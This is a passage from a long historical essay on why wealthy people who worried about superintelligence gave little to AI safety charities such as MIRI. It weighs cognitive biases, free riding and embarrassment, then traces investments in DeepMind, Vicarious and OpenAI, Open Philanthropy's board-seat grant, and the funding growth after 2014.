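Bostrom listed cognitive biases among the other barriers to action. Yudkowsky had already written about them at length in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), for a book that Bostrom co-edited. He described mistakes that psychologists had found in experiments and considered how each might affect people's thinking about human extinction. For example, people refuse to buy flood insurance even at subsidised prices far below its fair value, perhaps because they cannot imagine a flood worse than the last one. The same bias could lead people to underestimate the risk of human extinction, which nobody has lived through.

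His best-known example concerns birds. In 1991 the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues questioned 1,205 shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta. The questionnaire described migrating birds that die in ponds of waste oil, and asked how much the shopper's household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, a failure to value a large benefit much more than a small one. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and decide what to pay based on how that picture makes them feel. Another is that they pay for the satisfaction of doing something good, and would pay about the same however many birds they save.

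Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that Exxon sponsored the study. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Exxon stood to gain if surveys like this one looked unreliable, because governments could use them to claim damages for dead wildlife. Carson was not neutral either, since he had worked on a rival survey for the state of Alaska.

Carson thought the mall survey was too hurried to prove much. A few very large answers had also distorted the averages, and the median answer was $25 in all three groups. The shoppers had read percentages as well as numbers of birds, and "much less than 1 per cent" of the bird population does not sound very different from "about 2 per cent". David Schkade and John Payne later gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. Carson reanalysed their results without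 the two largest answers.

| Birds saved each year | Average in the mall survey | Average when thinking aloud | The same, without the two largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $122 | $88 |

In the last column, people do pay more to save more birds, but only 64 per cent more for a hundred times as many, and dropping inconvenient answers after the fact is a risky way to find an effect. Carson also counted more than 30 other tests that compared separate groups of people, and argued that careful surveys usually avoid the problem. The argument is now about how much more people ought to pay. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues were still disputing this with Desvousges and two co-authors in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), a quarter of a century after the mall survey. People do seem to respond to scale, but often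 much less than in proportion.

Yudkowsky also cited evidence about human lives, some of which has replicated poorly. In a 1997 experiment, people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000, as if each life counted for less in a larger disaster. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tried to repeat this. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three failed attempts to replicate the first of the original studies, all with the opposite result, and rates the overall outcome as mixed.

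Even if scope insensitivity is real, it is an odd explanation for the Singularity Institute's small budget. Somebody who ignores scale should value preventing extinction about as much as saving birds. If 17,000 people had each given $80, they would have matched all of MIRI's contributions in 2013. People say in surveys that they would give more than they actually do, so $80 is too high, but the bias still predicts many modest gifts rather than almost none. It can explain why people did not give a thousand times more to prevent extinction than to rescue animals, but not why the Institute's page on Causes.com was behind Romania Animal Rescue.

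Yudkowsky suspected that extinction sets off a different way of thinking. He had heard people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity did not deserve to survive. He called this observation anecdotal and admitted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk. In 2025, Davies and Roy-Stang were still discussing how biases could affect public views of AI. *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk*, a LessWrong post, draws on research in which people avoided learning about a problem when it seemed larger and more complex, and trusted institutions such as the government to handle it. A donor who assumed that somebody at a university must be working on superintelligence would fit this pattern. But the page also includes an objection to the research, which is that the researchers used global warming as their example, and people already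 have strong opinions about that.

### Waiting for someone else to move

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to free riding. In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. When people were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three participants sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it.

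The drop is larger than it looks, because if three people had each been as likely to act as a person alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke in 98 per cent of the groups. But the experiment was small. The famous percentages come from eight groups of three, of which three reported the smoke, and ten people with actors, of whom one did.

Psychologists give two main reasons for this bystander effect. Each person may feel less responsible because others could act instead, or may see everyone else looking calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky applied the second reason to existential risk. People sometimes asked him why more people weren't doing something about such a danger if it was real. He suggested that everyone might be asking the same question while trying not to look worried.

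Later research supports the bystander effect but suggests that victims often get help anyway. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 comparisons from bystander studies and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were there. Each person in a crowd may hesitate, but the victim needs only one or a few of them to act. A small charity similarly needed only a few donors, and Thiel and Tallinn gave it money.

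The smoke experiment is also an imperfect comparison because the people in the waiting room all knew equally little, so the others' calm was poor evidence. A philanthropist in 2010 could see that most AI researchers were unconcerned about superintelligence, and they knew more about AI than she did. Karnofsky treated their lack of interest as a reason for doubt. He may have been wrong to, but he had better grounds than the people who copied two actors.

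### The silent donors

Yudkowsky had seen a version of the bystander problem among his own supporters. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, an essay he posted on LessWrong in March 2009, he recalled sending several mailing lists an appeal for an unnamed non-profit, plainly the Institute. People quickly replied with reasons for not donating, or with ideas for getting the money from somebody else. Donations were also arriving, including one of $111.11 with an enthusiastic note, but none of the donors mentioned their gifts on the lists. A donor who read the discussion the next day would have found only arguments that she had made a mistake.

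He compared this with the synagogue of his childhood, where members called out their pledges from their seats. His explanation was that people who are proud of thinking for themselves find it easy to disagree in public but embarrassing to agree. An audience of programmers, atheists and science fiction readers was full of such people, so he urged them to speak up when they supported something.

The story is one man's memory of his own appeal, and he had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation. Some of the critics had asked about the Institute's mission, as Karnofsky would later do at much greater length. Still, the idea is more specific than most of the others, because it applies to the people the Institute was asking for donations. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to publish a list of donors, as MIRI does, so that hesitant supporters can see they would not be alone.

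*Money: The Unit of Caring*, another essay by Yudkowsky from the same month, was sterner. Yudkowsky argued that a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen could instead work that hour at her normal job and donate the pay, which would let the kitchen hire someone for several hours. He thought that people volunteer or talk because it feels better than writing a cheque. He also thought that what people will pay for shows what they care about, so someone who would spend $5 on a burrito but not give $5 to a cause cares more about the burrito.

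Applied to the concern-donation gap, this would mean that most of the people who voiced alarm did not care very much, but only if they thought the money would help. A mother who would spend everything she has to save her child may still refuse to pay $5 for a treatment she believes is useless. Karnofsky's refusal to recommend the Institute was of this kind. The essay's argument is fairer when applied to people who believed the Institute was doing vital work but only commented on a website and gave no money.

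Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky, offered a different explanation for why people talked about the risk without donating. He drew on a psychological theory that we think about distant times and places in broad principles, and about near things in practical detail, such as what they cost and who will do them. Hanson proposed that this division serves a social purpose. Our decisions about near things have to work, but our views about distant things have few consequences for us, so we can use them to show other people that we have good values. On this view, a conversation about machines in 2060 is mostly a chance to sound wise or noble, while a request for $500 that evening makes people think practically again.

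Hanson's idea fits the famous warnings quite well, since Joy, Posner and Gates all spoke about the future without asking readers to pay for anything. It fits Tallinn less well, because he thought an AGI disaster could come within a few decades, so the subject may not have been distant for him. Hanson's idea would therefore predict that people give more as they come to expect powerful AI sooner. That is hard to tell apart from the simpler view that people pay more to prevent dangers they expect to live to see.

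### Embarrassment and the new name

People also judge a donor by what she supports. The early Singularity Institute drew much of its audience from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. According to Timelines, it sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and again in 2005, when it was held in Caracas. By June 2006 Yudkowsky had drafted two chapters for an academic book, one about cognitive biases. *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), his email asking for corrections, went to eight mailing lists, at least three of them for transhumanists.

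A rich person worried about her reputation might not have wanted her name on a list next to people who hoped to live for ever. Films also hurt the subject's reputation. Yudkowsky complained that journalists writing about AI cited the *Terminator* series as if it were a documentary. Karnofsky had noticed people laughing at the subject, and Tallinn believed that many would not consider the arguments until somebody respectable repeated them.

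The Institute's changes in the winter of 2012–13 look at first like an attempt to escape this embarrassment. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a Californian organisation that teaches about new technologies, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. One supporter of the Institute, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the charity. On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that sounded like that of an ordinary academic department.

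But MIRI said it had agreed to change its name when it sold the Summit, so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University. The history of its website supports this. The Institute had moved its site to singularity.org in June 2012, an unlikely step for a charity trying to get away from the word, and by August 2013 Singularity University was using that address. The staff may have been glad to lose the old name, but they do not seem to have changed it mainly to attract millionaires who were nervous about it.

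There is no clear sign that the new name attracted donors either. Contributions rose by $323,000 in 2013, but MIRI also turned to mathematical research that year, which donors may have liked better than the name. Contributions fell slightly in 2014 and would have fallen much further without McCaleb's gift. This does not look like a lasting increase in donations from people who had previously been too embarrassed to give.

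Donations to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute are another check on whether embarrassment kept donors away. A philanthropist who liked the cause but did not want to be associated with its other supporters could have given there, and few did. The check is imperfect because Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and some people would have known that. But hardly anyone would be ashamed to say she had given money to Oxford. She could also have given anonymously to either group. Anonymity would not have helped if she was embarrassed in front of her own family or advisers, or if she had privately decided that serious people do not worry about such things. In the second case, the obstacle was more her doubt about the risk than her reputation.

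### Other causes had the same problems

Most of these explanations came from people who needed donations. Yudkowsky drew a salary from the Institute, and Bostrom ran an institute that was short of private money. Hanson had less at stake, although he was an associate of Bostrom's institute and shared much of its audience. Their explanations may still be right, but a fundraiser has a reason to prefer explanations in which the donor is selfish or confused, because they leave the charity's own plan out of the discussion.

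At the end of his chapter, Yudkowsky warned readers not to accuse people of psychological errors until they had dealt with their factual ones. By that standard, someone who wanted to blame bias for Karnofsky's refusal would first have to show that the Institute's work was likely to help. Biases can also favour giving. A donor may enjoy feeling that she belongs to the small group who have understood the greatest danger in history, or may keep giving because she does not want to admit that her earlier gifts achieved little.

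A harder problem for these explanations is that free riding and scope insensitivity affect almost every large cause. A stable climate is also a global public good, its benefits go largely to strangers and future generations, and the numbers involved are too large to picture. Yet in 2008 the Hewlett Foundation promised roughly half a billion dollars over five years to ClimateWorks, a new group that funds efforts to slow climate change. That is about $100 million a year, or 75 times the contributions MIRI received in 2013. If free riding and bias keep away nine-tenths of the money for both causes, they reduce both totals by the same proportion and don't explain the 75-fold difference.

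Asteroids are a closer comparison, because they could in principle cause human extinction. NASA's spending on finding and tracking dangerous ones grew from about $4 million in 2009 to about $40 million in 2014. Bostrom thought such natural disasters were extremely unlikely to destroy humanity within a century, and that machine superintelligence was a far more important subject. He also warned that new money for existential risk might go to smaller dangers that established scientists could study by familiar methods. Astronomers can predict how many asteroids a new telescope will find, but nobody in 2010 knew how much safer AI would be if the Singularity Institute hired two more researchers.

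Neither comparison is exact. NASA spends taxpayers' money, and taxes are the usual way to prevent free riding. By 2008, thousands of scientists were already studying climate change, and its effects were visible. But these differences concern what people believed about the danger and what they thought money could achieve, and have little to do with selfishness or an inability to respond emotionally to large numbers. Embarrassment could explain part of the contrast, because few people would have laughed at a gift to a climate charity. But it is among the hardest of these explanations to test, since people rarely admit to it.

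By the time Bill Gates said in January 2015 that superintelligence was a concern, his foundation had spent billions of dollars on vaccines and other health work for people he would never meet. He had not left those costs to others, and the foundation was well known for counting how many lives its money saved. If he gave little or nothing to AI safety, general selfishness and scope insensitivity are poor explanations. A better one is that he thought the danger was a few decades away, as he said at the time.

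## Investing in AI companies instead of donating

A rich person who worried about superintelligence could invest in a company that was trying to build AGI. The investment might make a profit, and as an owner she could ask the engineers how they planned to keep the machine under control. Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk had all bought shares in such companies by early 2014. All three also donated to groups working on the danger, though a good deal of the money went to investments instead.

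### Shane Legg's proposal

The AI researcher Shane Legg argued for something like this in an August 2009 blog post called "Funding safe AGI". He wrote that, from the outside, the Singularity Institute seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming for a design it could prove correct, had any hope of being safe. He thought betting on one tightly constrained project was almost certain to fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that stalled and finding new ones. It would also develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

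Holden Karnofsky later pointed out that nobody knew what kind of machine the Institute's theory had to fit. Legg's plan avoids this problem, but it also funds more attempts to build the machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each team has a 10 per cent chance of building an AGI and that the late safety work succeeds half the time. Backing one team then gives a 5 per cent chance of a safe AGI and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster. With five teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent, and if the first success settles the matter, the chances of a safe AGI and of a disaster each rise to about 20 per cent. This is worthwhile only if someone else would otherwise have built AGI with a lower chance of it being safe.

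Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted the last step, saying in an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy that he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and showing its developers results that would make their machine safe. His objection is stronger against a stranger with a theory than against Legg's parent organisation, which would own part of the project and might have known its engineers for years. A bigger worry is that teams the parent organisation dropped could take what they had learned to a funder who did not care about safety.

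Nobody set up the organisation Legg had proposed. A LessWrong reader with savings to invest in friendly AGI suggested a similar public fund, with the Institute rating each company's safety. Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and was then looking for an investor himself.

### Ben Goertzel's appeal

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel, who had stopped being the Institute's director of research that year, estimated on his blog what it would cost to build a human-level AGI. He had just finished a 900-page book on how to do it. He wanted to pay 33 people about $130,000 a year each, or $4.3 million in total, and computers and an office would bring the annual cost to $5 million. Over five years that came to $25 million, or between $10 million and $13 million in a cheaper country. At the end he hoped to have an "AGI toddler", a program with roughly the general abilities of a small child.

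Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford this. He wrote that many were interested and would have paid if they had been confident it would work. But if they asked an AI expert at the local university, the expert would probably say that human-level AI was centuries away, and few of them would read 900 pages. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as startling as the first satellite, but he could not see how to produce one without the money.

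The Singularity Institute had the same difficulty raising money, so the lack of funding was not specific to AI safety. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has no reason to fund efforts to build it or make it safe.

Goertzel's lack of funding also limits how much investing can explain. His company Webmind employed 45 AGI researchers during the internet boom, until 2001, but by 2010 he was keeping a handful of people at work with small contracts. If rich people who worried about superintelligence were choosing not to donate to the Institute in those years, they were not giving the money to Goertzel instead.

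One anonymous reader was glad that Goertzel had no funding, because nobody had yet solved the problem of Friendly AI. Goertzel answered that theorising without building and testing AGI systems was unlikely to solve it. On 29 October 2010 he replied to such critics at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea was that an advanced AGI would very probably end the human race unless its makers had first proved it friendly. Goertzel was still an adviser to the Institute at the time.

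### DeepMind

Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis were more successful. They approached Thiel at the Singularity Summit. Hassabis, a former chess champion, won Thiel's backing by talking about a key tension in the game, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023).

In December 2010 Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, which valued the company at about $5 million. The $2.3 million figure comes from *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a Blockworks newsletter that draws on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby writes that no other capital was available, and the founders were desperate enough to pitch the company to an investor's wife and three sons, the youngest in middle school.

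Thiel gave the Singularity Institute about $250,000 in the year to February 2011, and DeepMind got about nine times as much, $2.3 million. But the DeepMind money came from a venture capital firm, which invests other people's money as well as its partners' own and promises its investors a return, so Thiel was not free to give all of it to a charity. He probably did not see the two payments as opposites, since he remembered the Institute as a project to speed up AI.

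Tallinn had a safety reason for investing. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, and he sat on its board. He told Semafor in 2023, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he had wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If a company is going to raise the money anyway, a worried investor who takes up part of the round adds nothing to its funds and replaces an owner who would never have asked about safety.

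The argument is weaker when money is short, because the worried investor adds to the total a company can raise. DeepMind was short of money for most of its time as an independent company. In 2013 it was trying to raise $65 million when Founders Fund withdrew a promised $10 million. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and the company came close to missing its payroll. An investor has the most influence over a company that cannot raise money elsewhere, but their money also does the most to speed up that company's work.

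Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI rather than to earn a return. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk puts the investment at $5 million.

DeepMind overcame its money troubles with the kind of demonstration Goertzel had wanted. It built a program that learned to play old Atari games using only the screen's pixels and the score. Without reading a book about it, investors who had grown up with the games could see that the program worked. The Singularity Institute had no similar demonstration because it could not point to a catastrophe that its theory had prevented.

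Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in early 2014. If Tallinn still held 1 per cent, his share was worth $6.5 million, about four times the total donations MIRI credits to him. Founders Fund's stake is harder to value because later funding rounds must have diluted it. If the fund still held a quarter of the company, which is a guess, its stake was worth about $160 million, or 120 times the contributions MIRI received in 2013. A donor with such an opportunity could have done far more for safety by investing first, provided he then gave away the profit. Thiel's gifts to MIRI ended in 2015, the year after the sale.

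### Vicarious

Vicarious, a second AGI company, had raised money in the meantime. The Californian start-up, founded in 2010, was writing software based on how the brain processes information. On 21 August 2012 it announced $15 million from investors, as Good Ventures (2012) reported. Good Ventures, the lead investor, was a for-profit firm owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Founders Fund also took part, and had led an earlier round that Moskovitz joined, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz* (2012). By January 2015 the company had raised $70 million from backers including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2015).

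The investors' public reasons were hopeful. Moskovitz, who joined the board, said the technology could improve all lives and revolutionise every industry. Thiel said Vicarious was bringing us closer to a future in which computers reason just like humans. Cari Tuna, then engaged to Moskovitz, came closest to expressing worry when she said it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world". People rarely discuss human extinction in a press release about a start-up, so the lack of any mention of danger is weak evidence of what the investors thought.

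Tuna had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute three months earlier. The $15 million, only part of which came from Good Ventures, was about 15 times what the Institute received in contributions in 2012. The couple are a poor example of worried people who preferred to invest, since neither seems to have said publicly by then that superintelligence worried them. Good Ventures had also promised all its earnings to the couple's foundation, so the investment was not quite an alternative to charity.

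| Who | AI companies | Groups working on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | $2.3 million in DeepMind and part of the $15 million for Vicarious, both through Founders Fund | $1,627,000 to MIRI over about ten years |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 1 per cent of DeepMind, and by 2023 more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups | $1,631,447 to MIRI, and gifts to several other groups |
| Elon Musk | $5 million in DeepMind and an unknown sum in Vicarious | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 |
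| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Part of the $15 million for Vicarious | $15.9 million to MIRI through Open Philanthropy, all after 2013 |

Thiel and Tallinn put more into companies than into MIRI. But a donor loses the whole amount, while an investor who expects to get his money back isn't giving anything up. Someone who invests $1 million in a company and gives $100,000 to a charity may therefore be making a bigger sacrifice for the charity.

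### OpenAI's billion dollars

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, so its first backers were donors, but their donations funded an attempt to build AGI. According to FindLaw's copy of *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the founders started it because they had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI and agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement".

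OpenAI's founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote in an email that they needed a much larger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others did not provide (OpenAI, 2024).

OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion pledged. By March 2024 it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*, which repeats another news site's reading of the tax filings, gives a total of $133.2 million up to 2021, about 13 per cent of the pledge. Counting the full $1 billion as donations from people worried about superintelligence would overstate what they gave more than sevenfold.

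Judge Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's gifts to OpenAI at about $38 million. Musk paid $12.7 million of this towards office space between 2016 and 2020, and the rest in about five quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. In September 2017 he said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to keeping it a non-profit. OpenAI says he had himself wanted majority ownership of a for-profit version, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The next year OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a collection of reports from the later trial.

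Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged him. Musk promised to appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal already under way, but that appeal is in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The judge described the record of Musk's gifts as undisputed, so the figures for them do not depend on either case.

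Even the money that did arrive was very large compared with the safety groups' budgets. In August 2015 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). One of Musk's quarterly payments would have covered both budgets for two and a half years. He spent more than three times as much on OpenAI's offices as the Singularity Institute and MIRI received in contributions from 2010 to 2013.

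The donations were still too small to build a superintelligence. In 2000 Yudkowsky had guessed that between $100 million and $1 billion might be enough. In December 2018 Musk wrote to OpenAI that even several hundred million would not be enough, and that it needed billions every year. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it, more than seven times what all the donors had given.

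### The $30 million board seat

In March 2017, when OpenAI was still only a non-profit, Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to OpenAI, $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that he and one other board member would oversee the work on safety and governance. It expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and relatively little from what the money would pay for. Good Ventures acknowledged in its summary of the grant that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing AI research in general.

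Karnofsky had thought the Singularity Institute's research came too early. A seat on the board of an organisation building advanced AI let him wait until there was something to make safe, much as Legg had suggested. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) reports that MIRI got $3.75 million over three years that October, an eighth of the sum.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was also close to people at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked there, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with him, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties helped him understand OpenAI better than most funders did, but also made it harder for him to judge it impartially.

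*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), the best-known criticism, appeared within weeks. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI cared little about the money and so must have wanted the public approval of a funder known for its interest in safety.

Later figures weaken Hoffman's argument about the money. The $30 million grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, but about 23 per cent of the $133.2 million it received. After Musk stopped his quarterly payments, the grant's yearly instalment of $10 million was at least a fifth of what OpenAI raised in 2018. This partly supports Karnofsky's case, since a board listens more carefully to a donor it needs, but it also makes it harder to claim that the grant did nothing to speed OpenAI up.

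*What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a friendlier account. One contributor remembers that Altman was relaxed about the grant and would not have minded a refusal. A commenter adds that Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though it is hard to show that any one board member changed an outcome. The same commenter rejects the idea that the grant created OpenAI, which was already 15 months old when it received the grant.

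### Safety bought or danger hastened

Almost from the start, people feared that these investments would hasten the danger. After the Vicarious announcement in 2012, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a LessWrong post, described a scenario in which the $15 million set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that went to basic AGI research, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work, with little incentive to be careful. A reader replied that the world had probably already put about 150,000 person-years into AI, so this would add 1 per cent. Others objected that very little of that earlier work had been aimed at AGI.

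The imagined flood of investment now looks small. AI Impacts provisionally estimates that investment in AI start-ups was about $5 billion in 2016 alone and growing by around 50 per cent a year. Most of those start-ups were not trying to build AGI, and there is no sign that Vicarious caused the boom. But the size of the boom matters to the argument about displacing money. By 2016, if a worried investor stayed away from a promising company, somebody else would often have soon invested instead, whereas in 2010 the company might have gone without the money.

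DeepMind is therefore the most important case. Google bought it, OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google, and Amodei and others later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. If DeepMind had failed for lack of $2.3 million, some of this might have happened later or not at all. However, Google had its own AI researchers, and machine learning was improving quickly in universities too. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, a forum post, asks what would have happened without such early support, and nobody has a good way to find out. Karnofsky has accepted the general point that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

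The argument that investors bought safety depends on their influence lasting, and at DeepMind it seems not to have lasted well. Shareholders lost their stakes when Google bought the company, so any remaining influence had to come from the founders' terms of sale. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from 2026, says that Hassabis sold on condition that Google would not allow uses such as autonomous weapons. It also describes how the researcher Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the American military use its models for almost anything. The condition may still have been worth something for the several years it held, but the influence was weakest once the technology had become powerful, which is when Legg had intended it to matter.

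Tallinn himself was harsher, telling Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that the companies he had backed would not sign a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He had never invested in OpenAI, although Kahn lists him among its early backers. He had led a $124 million investment in Anthropic and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's former director, to join its board. He still thought Anthropic more careful than any other company he had seen. But even at the time he had mixed feelings about the investment, because a new company founded for safety was also one more competitor.

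Tallinn may be too hard on himself. If his money mostly displaced other people's, as he intended, the companies would have grown about as fast without him, and he lost little by trying. This defence does not cover the first investment in DeepMind, which came from Founders Fund rather than Tallinn, because there was hardly any other money to displace at the time.

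## How larger donations arrived between 2014 and 2017

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, about ten times what MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute spent in a year. Until then, rich people who worried about superintelligence but didn't want to own part of an AI company had only a few small organisations to give to. By the end of 2017 universities and companies had safety researchers too, and a large foundation was looking for more people to fund. People who had made money from cryptocurrency were also donating.

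### A book and a conference

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Holden Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, he recalled two years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving a machine goals that match human values. Karnofsky's friends in AI research told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

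The book may also have helped MIRI raise money. MIRI's contributions fell by about 7 per cent in 2014, but GiveWell quotes MIRI as explaining that the 2013 total included a one-off gift of about $525,000. This was probably Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency, which arrived around January 2014 but which MIRI may have counted in its 2013 total. If so, his gift should be subtracted from 2013 rather than 2014. Without it, contributions rose 54 per cent, from about $804,000 in 2013 to $1,237,557 in 2014. The year's warnings may have brought in donors, but MIRI's turn to mathematical research in 2013 could also explain the increase.

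In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to Soares (2015), who had become MIRI's executive director, the groups that studied long-term AI risk met Russell, the presidents of two leading AI associations, and staff from DeepMind and Vicarious there. Many researchers then signed an open letter calling for more work to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". A longer document listed possible research topics and drew heavily on MIRI's work.

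Someone could sign the letter without believing that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and Karnofsky did not treat it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. GiveWell saw a reason for concern whether the signatories thought losing control of advanced AI was a serious problem or had signed without thinking about it. In the first case, people with relevant knowledge were worried, and in the second, the people best placed to examine the problem were not doing so. The second reason is weaker, because careless signatures are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. But they do suggest that a philanthropist should not assume the experts have already examined the danger.

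### Three hundred applications

Musk announced his gift later that month. Volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute, so it could not have spent $10 million on its own staff. It held a competition for research grants instead, and a panel of experts reviewed the proposals. Musk therefore did not have to judge whether a particular mathematician was any good, which donors considering the Singularity Institute had found difficult.

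According to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, the first round was to give out about $6 million. Applicants could propose ways to prove that a program does what its designers specified, or to keep control of it while it runs. They could also study whether the law should ban some autonomous weapons, how automation would affect jobs, and which AI policies would work.

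The competition received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that Open Philanthropy helped evaluate them and concluded that the good proposals would cost more than the money available. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the enlarged total. The competition funded 37 projects, or roughly one application in eight. MIRI's researchers were involved in four of the grants and led two.

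These numbers help test the claim that donors had held back because there was nothing worth funding. The $100 million is a poor measure of useful work, since academics will apply for almost any grant that fits their interests, and many of the topics had little to do with superintelligence. The roughly $7.2 million, more than five times what MIRI received in 2014, is a better minimum because experts had judged those proposals worth funding. But most of these projects were not available to fund in 2010. Researchers wrote the proposals because someone had offered to pay for them, so a donor who waited for good proposals to appear first might have waited a long time.

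### Why Open Philanthropy waited

Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. Its staff already knew the arguments for concern and wanted to find out why so few computer scientists had taken them up. They interviewed three senior professors that spring. In June Karnofsky wrote that the inactivity might reflect "justified confidence that action is not needed now", but he guessed that it did not. When his team heard about the Puerto Rico conference, they paused the investigation and planned to send people there.

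The conference persuaded Karnofsky that the danger was real, but Musk's gift gave him a new reason to hesitate. The developments that had convinced him might have convinced other donors too, and the field might no longer need Open Philanthropy's money. If a field has $10 million of good projects and one donor has just offered $10 million, then even if the danger is serious, a second donor would do better to fund something else.

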